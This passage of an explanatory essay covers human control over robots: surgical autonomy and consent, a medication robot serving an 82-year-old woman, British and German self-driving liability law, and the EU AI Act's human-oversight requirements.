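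If a robot does part of the operation while a surgeon watches, that safeguard remains, though the surgeon may have less time to use it. At level 5 it would disappear, and the patient's instructions would have to cover far more than any patient could foresee. Even at lower levels, patients should be told which steps the robot will perform, who will watch it and how often people have had to take over. Since the Supreme Court's *Montgomery* ruling in 2015, British doctors have had to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. That duty seems to cover how often people have had to take over from the robot.

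### A robot that looks after someone's tablets

In care, independence is usually the value most at risk. HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, describes older people who worry about "bossy" robots and want to keep the right to decline a robot's suggestions. In one study it draws on, participants rejected any physical restraint by a robot, even when it was intended to help, but accepted repeated reminders to take medicine.

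Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, use a medication robot to show why one fixed setting won't suit everyone. Some people need only a spoken reminder, while a person with dementia may need the robot to come and find them. A person may also need more help as their condition gets worse. People miss doses if the robot helps too little and lose independence if it helps too much.

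Suppose a woman of 82 lives alone and takes a heart tablet at eight every morning. Her robot could have these settings:

| Setting | What the robot does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remind | Announces the time once | She is in the garden and misses the dose |
| Repeat | Announces it every ten minutes until she answers | She takes the tablet just to get some peace |
| Bring | Finds her and holds out the tablet | She feels watched, or takes a dose twice |
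| Report | Also tells a nurse about a missed dose | She loses some privacy |

From a patient's point of view, a care robot is under prior control if a nurse chose its setting and timetable last month. The arrangement is better if the patient can tell the robot to stop and it does.

A care robot may detect that a woman's tablet is still in its compartment after she was due to take it. If she forgot, the robot should do more to get her to take it, but if she chose to skip it because it makes her dizzy, doing more would override her. The robot can't tell which from the compartment, so it has to ask her and accept the answer. That works less well if she has dementia, because she may say no without understanding what the tablet is for.

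The robot can also be wrong about whether she took it. Suppose she should take 60 doses over two months and forgets 3, and the sensor fails to register 5 percent of the 57 she takes. The robot will record about 3 real misses and 3 false ones. If it brought a replacement each time, it would offer her a double dose about as often as it made up for a missed one. These figures are invented, but they suggest the robot should check with a person before replacing a dose of any drug that is dangerous in excess.

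A variable robot also needs a rule for changing its setting, such as starting to bring the tablets after three missed doses in a week. This could be the right response if her memory is failing, but the wrong one if she just had flu that week. The change is also hard to reverse, because once the robot brings every tablet, she cannot show that she would have remembered by herself. The designer could build in a monthly trial in which the robot goes back to simple reminders, at least for drugs where one late dose does little harm.

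Little is known about how patients would experience these ways of controlling robots. Reinmund and colleagues reviewed 42 papers on robots with variable autonomy and found no qualitative evidence about people's experiences with them.

### When patient, nurse and family disagree

Suppose the woman wants only reminders, her nurse wants a report of every missed dose, and her daughter wants the robot to keep asking until her mother takes the tablet. The robot can't do what all three want. The tracking condition for meaningful human control doesn't help much here, because it requires a system to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans but includes no rule for whose reasons come first.

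Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, adults are presumed able to make their own decisions unless someone shows otherwise, and an unwise decision is not enough to show it. If the woman understands what may happen without the tablet, she decides whether to take it. A nurse who may not force her to take it may not use a robot to force her either. The daughter does not gain authority over her mother's medicine by paying for the robot, or by being right that her mother is being foolish.

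The nurse's claim is stronger, because a nurse who is responsible for the treatment needs to know if it has stopped. This justifies telling the nurse about missed doses of important drugs, but it doesn't justify sending the daughter a daily record of what her mother does at home. If the woman can no longer make the decision, others must decide in her best interests, taking her past and present wishes into account and consulting the people close to her. She could make this easier for them by exercising prior control herself, choosing while she still can how the robot should treat her later.

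A designer can build these distinctions into the robot by creating separate permissions for changing the timetable, receiving reports and switching the robot off. Many household devices have a single administrator account, which in practice gives control to whoever set up the device. For a care robot, that person will often be a relative.

### Who answers for the driving

A robot car can injure people who have no relationship with its owner, so the law has to settle responsibility beforehand. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and the German rules divide it in different ways:

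| Who is involved | Britain, under the 2024 Act | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| A driver who must watch the road while the car helps | The driver | The driver |
| A person at the wheel who may look away until the car asks them to take over | The company behind the self-driving system answers for the driving | The person is still legally the driver, but may look away if they stay ready to take over |
| A remote driver | Outside the Act's self-driving rules, because a person is controlling the car | The remote driver counts as the driver |
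| Only a passenger who chose the destination | The company behind the system, plus a licensed operator who oversees the journey | The owner is liable for harm even without fault, and must provide a technical supervisor who can switch the car off |

Under the British Act, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the car drives before it may use the roads. Regulators can fine this company or withdraw its authorisation, and managers who hide safety information can face prosecution. The Act requires such cars to drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver.

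The person at the wheel becomes a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. They still have other duties, such as insuring the car, and they become responsible for the driving again if the car asks them to take over and the time allowed runs out. This is much better than blaming a driver who got no warning, but how well it works depends on how much time the car allows, since someone who has been reading needs longer to take over than someone who was watching the road.

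The Act doesn't remove every moral crumple zone. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had to monitor the car and intervene immediately, so under the British definition the car was not driving itself. A safety driver in the same position in Britain would probably still be held responsible for the driving, even if the company had designed the job badly.

Anyone injured by a self-driving car in Britain can claim from the car's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove which piece of software failed.

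Most of the British system has not yet taken effect. The government plans to complete it in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, it announced that companies could run small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026.

Germany's remote-driving regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It allows a person at a control station to drive a car on public roads in approved areas, for instance to deliver an empty hire car to a customer. It makes sense to treat that person as the driver, since they steer the car, but they depend on a radio link they don't maintain. In *Remote Driving*, the Law Commission of England and Wales (2023) advised that remote drivers should not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a lost connection, and that the company should be responsible for those. This seems fairer, because the company chose the network.

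A technical supervisor in Germany works more like one of Waymo's remote assistants. The supervisor can approve a manoeuvre the car proposes, or switch the car off, but doesn't steer.

The passenger in a driverless taxi gives the car a goal but needs hardly any system understanding. This is compatible with van Diggelen and colleagues' argument that the operator of a face-seeking drone can't just trust the manufacturer, because that operator has chosen somebody to kill and the passenger has only chosen a destination. The important moral decisions on the journey, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, are much the same whoever the passenger is, so it is reasonable for a company to make them in advance, provided that it has to answer for them.

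### What the EU requires of a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets general rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
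- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it has done;
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. This matters in surgery, because a robot that freezes may leave a clip half closed on an artery. If taken seriously, Article 14 also rules out set-and-forget control of high-risk systems, since nobody can oversee a machine that is out of contact. However, the Act doesn't apply to weapons or other systems used only for military purposes, where set-and-forget control matters most. It also leaves cars largely to the EU's vehicle approval rules, which must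 take requirements like those of Article 14 into account in future.

As passed in 2024, the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs independent approval, which would cover most surgical robots. A medication robot might also qualify, depending on what it does, though a simple talking reminder probably would not. Even if a medication robot does qualify, the care provider would usually appoint the person who has the stop button under Article 14. The patient might not have one, so the article does not settle the argument between the woman, her nurse and her daughter.

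These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software for hiring staff, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

### Why surgeons kept the controls and taxi drivers lost them

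Taxi passengers and surgical patients have much the same control as they did before robots. Passengers have always named a destination and left the driving to someone else, and patients have always left the operating to a surgeon. But robotaxi companies have replaced the driver, while hospitals have kept the surgeon and mostly provided a better instrument.

Money explains part of this. One remote assistant can serve dozens of robotaxis, so a company saves most of its drivers' wages. A surgical robot that works by itself still needs a surgeon for each patient, and the hospital has to pay that surgeon. Krieger told Science Friday that his robots would work under "always surgeon supervision", and hoped that they would spare tired surgeons some of the work late in the day, which may be a benefit.

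It is also easier to stop a car than an operation. A driverless taxi that can't handle a situation can usually pull over, although San Francisco's firefighters have found that this can cause harm. A surgical robot that stops after cutting an artery needs someone beside it who can finish the operation, and that person has to keep in practice. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, finds that surgeons still have the main authority over planning, decisions during the operation and emergency takeovers.

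Developers also have far less data for training surgical robots than for training robotaxis. Every robotaxi records its journeys, often along the same streets. Yee and colleagues cite a US sample in which surgeons did three-quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. The gallbladder robot learned from about 17 hours of operating.

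The regulations have also developed in opposite directions. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it assumes that the surgeon controls the instruments continuously and is responsible for safety. A manufacturer can get a robot cleared more easily if it resembles earlier ones, which favours direct operation. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would need the FDA's strictest form of approval. The British and German road laws, by contrast, give driverless cars a legal status.

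Surgery need not always rely on direct operation. For some work on bone and the eye, surgeons already watch while a machine follows an approved plan. Before they could do the same in gallbladder surgery, they would need evidence that a robot can cope with bleeding and breathing in a living patient, and some patients would have to agree to be among the first treated this way.
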